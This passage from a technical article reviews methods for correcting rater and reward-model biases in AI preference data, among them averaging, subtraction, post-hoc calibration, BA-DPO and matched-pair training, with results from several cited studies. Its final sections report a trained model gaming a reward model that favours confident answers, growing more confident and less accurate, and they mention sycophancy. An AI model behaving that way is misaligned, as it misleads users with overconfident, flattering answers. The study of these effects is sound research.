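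Telling raters about the feature works well only if they can judge how much it influences them and adjust by the right amount. Crowd workers who were told a tweet's likely dialect rated it less offensive, but they may have overcorrected. Asking a narrower question helps establish that the feature is irrelevant, but raters may still rely on it. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to check for specific kinds of error, and the workers still missed more of them in answers that sounded authoritative.

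Another option is to collect ratings of both versions and average them. If raters give the confident version 4.0 and the hesitant one 3.7, the answer gets 3.85 whichever way its author wrote it. The error of this average is never larger than the average of the two separate errors, but it can be larger than the smaller one. If the correct rating is 3.7, averaging reduces the error for the confident version from 0.3 to 0.15 but raises the error for the hesitant version from 0 to 0.15. Averaging also doesn't remove errors common to both versions.

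Averaging is most practical for features such as the order of two answers, where the second version requires no rewriting. For tone, somebody has to rewrite and check every item. With yes-or-no labels, averaging produces a tie when the two versions get different labels, which is a good reason to ask an expert. In the first section's table, an expert who checked only the 180 flipped claims would correct 180 mistakes.

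### Subtracting the shift

Subtracting the measured bias takes less work because the tester needs matched pairs only for a sample of items. Suppose the sample shows that confident wording adds 0.30 points, and raters give a confident answer 4.1 and a different, hesitant answer 3.9. Subtracting 0.30 from the confident answer's rating leaves 3.8, so the hesitant answer now leads by 0.1.

Adding 0.30 to the hesitant answer would give it the same lead, at 4.2 to 4.1. An invariance test can't show which pair of scores is right. The choice doesn't matter for a ranking, but it does if a website publishes every answer that scores at least 4.0. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain. With the interval of 0.16 to 0.44 from the earlier example, the hesitant answer could be from 0.04 behind to 0.24 ahead.

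Subtracting one figure from every confident answer assumes that tone affects them all equally. Suppose it adds only 0.10 points to right answers but 0.50 to wrong ones. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, the average shift is still 0.30:

| Answer | Hesitant | Confident | Confident, minus 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.60 |
| Wrong | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.85 |

When the right answer is confident and the wrong one hesitant, the right answer is originally rated higher, 3.90 to 3.65. Subtraction lowers its rating to 3.60, which puts it below the wrong answer. When the wrong answer is confident and the right one hesitant, subtraction reduces the wrong answer's lead from 0.35 to 0.05. When both are confident, the wrong answer is still 0.25 ahead after subtraction.

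Averaging the ratings of the two versions fails here too, because the right answer gets 3.85 and the wrong one gets 3.90. Rewriting every answer in a hesitant tone would work, because raters distinguish right from wrong better in that tone. A tester could discover this with a sensitivity test, by planting errors in answers of both tones and checking which tone's ratings fall more. But subtracting the proper amount from each answer's rating would require knowing which answers are right, which is what the ratings were meant to establish.

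The size of a shift can depend on what is being rated. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, saying that a person had written a comment raised ratings of fallacious comments by almost a full point but hardly changed ratings of sound ones. Subtracting the average shift would have made the ratings of sound comments roughly half a point too low.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct length bias in reward models without matched pairs. They fit a curve that predicts a model's score from an answer's length, then subtract the prediction, assuming that true quality is unrelated to length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. They report that language models trained with the corrected scores consistently won more comparisons in a test that adjusts for length.

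In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested the method on five reward models, each of which scored 64 answers to every question. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all questions together, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among answers to the same question. The second result matters more, because a reward model's job is to choose between answers to the same question. On maths problems, the correction lowered one model's accuracy in choosing answers from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

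Some questions need longer answers than others, so a curve fitted across questions can differ from the effect of length within a single question. Matched pairs avoid this because both versions answer the same question. Lamparth and colleagues also used the same correction strength for every model, and tuning it might have given better results.

### BA-DPO: subtracting during training

Ferrara and colleagues build the subtraction into training. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate reward model. DPO treats every vote as evidence of quality, so the model learns any bias that most raters share.

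Bias-Adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, adds a term for bias towards a feature that the developer has declared in advance. In the notation of the earlier rating model, the probability that rater *j* prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P_j(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + (\beta + b_j)(z_A - z_B)\big).$$

As before, *q* is quality, *z* is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, β is the bias raters share, *b* is the bias specific to each rater, and σ turns a number into a probability. The bias term is zero if both answers have the feature or neither does.

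During training, BA-DPO gives less weight to a vote if bias helps to explain it. If two answers are equally good but only one has the feature, about 73% of raters with a total bias of 1 will vote for the one that has it. Ordinary DPO gives every vote a weight of 0.5, and so pushes the model towards the feature. BA-DPO gives votes for the feature a weight of 0.27 and votes against it a weight of 0.73. The two pushes cancel, since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73.

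β is hard to find because if we raise it by 1 and lower the quality of every answer with the feature by 1, the formula predicts exactly the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, as long as raters' assignments overlap enough, votes are enough to determine how raters' biases differ from one another, but not their average. So nobody can tell from votes alone whether raters share a bias or the feature deserves the extra credit.

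A developer has to decide how often the trained model should produce the feature. The default target in BA-DPO is the rate of the reference model, which is the language model before preference training. This target also preserves any bias the reference model already had. The developer can instead set a different target, such as equal use of men's and women's names.

For their first experiment, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to 7,177 pairs of answers and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and Black-sounding names. In the second, they used votes from 227 real people and declared length as the feature, counting an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. They tested a small model with 0.5 billion parameters and a larger one with 8 billion. These results are for the version that estimates only the shared bias:

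| Outcome | Model | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a woman's name | Small | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| | Larger | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Probability of a Black-sounding name | Small | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| | Larger | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length (tokens) | Small | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| | Larger | 310 | 378 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed most of the shift in names, but the simulated raters voted according to the formula above, which BA-DPO assumes. The experiment shows that BA-DPO can correct this kind of bias, but not that real raters' biases take that form. Estimating each rater's own bias as well hardly changed the trained models. This is as expected, because a model isn't given any information about who will read its answer and so can't adapt to one rater's quirks.

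With real raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. Removing more might not have been better, since some of the extra length may have been useful, so Ferrara and colleagues checked how well each model predicted votes it hadn't trained on. After DPO, predictions were more accurate when the two answers differed in length than when they didn't, by 13 points for the small model and 9 or 10 for the larger one. This suggests that the models had learned the raters' preference for length. BA-DPO reduced the gap to between 0 and 5 points. Another method, which used a fixed penalty for length, removed 77–89% of the lengthening but made the gap negative, so its models had learned to prefer shorter answers.

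### Training on pairs that isolate length

Developers can train a reward model on examples where length does not indicate which answer is better, instead of modelling the bias. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They had GPT-4o-mini change the length of the answers while keeping the content, for example by adding or deleting filler. Separately, it changed the content while keeping the length, for example by removing details.

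When a reward model preferred a long answer, A, to a short one, B, Kim and colleagues attributed the preference to length if it changed in more than half of the comparisons that altered only length. They did so for 47% of the pairs. They then trained reward models to prefer B to a version of A cut to B's length, and to prefer A to an equally long version of A with worse content. The first type of training comparison relied on a reward model's changed preferences, not on new human ratings.

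The table shows how often one reward model chose the better answer before and after this training. The first row uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and the others come from RewardBench:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

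The retrained model no longer favours long answers, but guessing would score about 50% in every row, so these results don't show that it can identify good ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the training reduced length bias without harming general performance, although the model's score on ordinary chat fell by 23 points. However, its score for choosing factual answers on a newer version of RewardBench rose from 36.4% to 46.1%.

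The retrained reward model was more useful for training a language model. The new language model's answers were 45% shorter than those of a model trained on the original reward model's scores, and its win rate against Llama 2 was higher, at 33% compared with 28%. After adjusting for length, the win rates were 37% and 19%. Shorter answers alone can't explain the improvement, because another correction method produced similarly short answers that won only 11% of the time. The additional training on content may have contributed as much as the removal of length bias.

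Training on pairs also relies on the rewrites changing only what they were meant to change. An automatic filter accepted more than 99% of the rewrites meant to preserve content, but Chen and colleagues' annotators often couldn't agree on whether padding had changed a claim. Training on pairs can also teach a model to penalise a feature instead of ignoring it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining did.

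### Does correcting for length remove useful information?

The first row of Kim and colleagues' results covers only cases where people preferred the shorter answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also looked at the other cases. It compared an ordinary reward model with two existing methods for correcting length bias. One balances the training data so that longer answers don't win more often. The other trains separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps both scores and learns from each question how much length should count.

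| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer | Errors on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Length score discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted to the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

In the last column, both existing corrections more than doubled errors on "length-sensitive" prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as evidence that suppressing length can remove informative content, but the label is misleading. Bu and colleagues called a pair length-sensitive whenever the preferred answer wasn't the shorter one, regardless of what the prompt asked. A reward model that stops favouring length will almost inevitably make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the others, even if length never carried any useful information.

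The 3–4 point fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of a loss, but still ambiguous. Accuracy here means agreement with people who may themselves favour long answers, so a model that stopped copying their bias would also agree with them less. Bu and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it learns from those people's choices when length should count.

Matched pairs could distinguish between the two explanations. A good correction should stop padding from changing a reward model's score, while still letting the score rise when an added sentence answers part of the question.

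### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also make a model rely on another feature. Ferrara and colleagues saw this when they declared only the gender of the names in their simulated data. The probability of a Black-sounding name stayed at 99%, and BA-DPO removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names, compared with 89% when they declared both features. The model increasingly signed with the names of Black women, so learning the racial bias also brought back much of the gender bias.

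Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to earn high scores from a reward model, and deducted points for every token in its answers. These are the results with no penalty and with their strongest one, 8 points per 100 tokens:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
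| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Model's average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, while reward models already favour confident answers.

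Accuracy fell by 15 points, but the cause is less clear. Confidence rose by only 4 points, and the researchers didn't test whether the model had come to rely more on sounding confident to earn its score. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. With half the penalty, accuracy was 52%, a result that could easily be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends partly on which features occur together in the answers of the language model a developer later trains. For example, a length penalty will remove hedges if the model's long answers tend to be hedged, or repetition if they tend to be repetitive. None of the 30 published corrections the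 researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

One recommendation is to use the corrected reward model to train a language model, or to select among its answers, and then measure correctness along with features nobody meant to change. These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers should repeat the check with at least two language models from different families, since a correction that works for one may fail for another.
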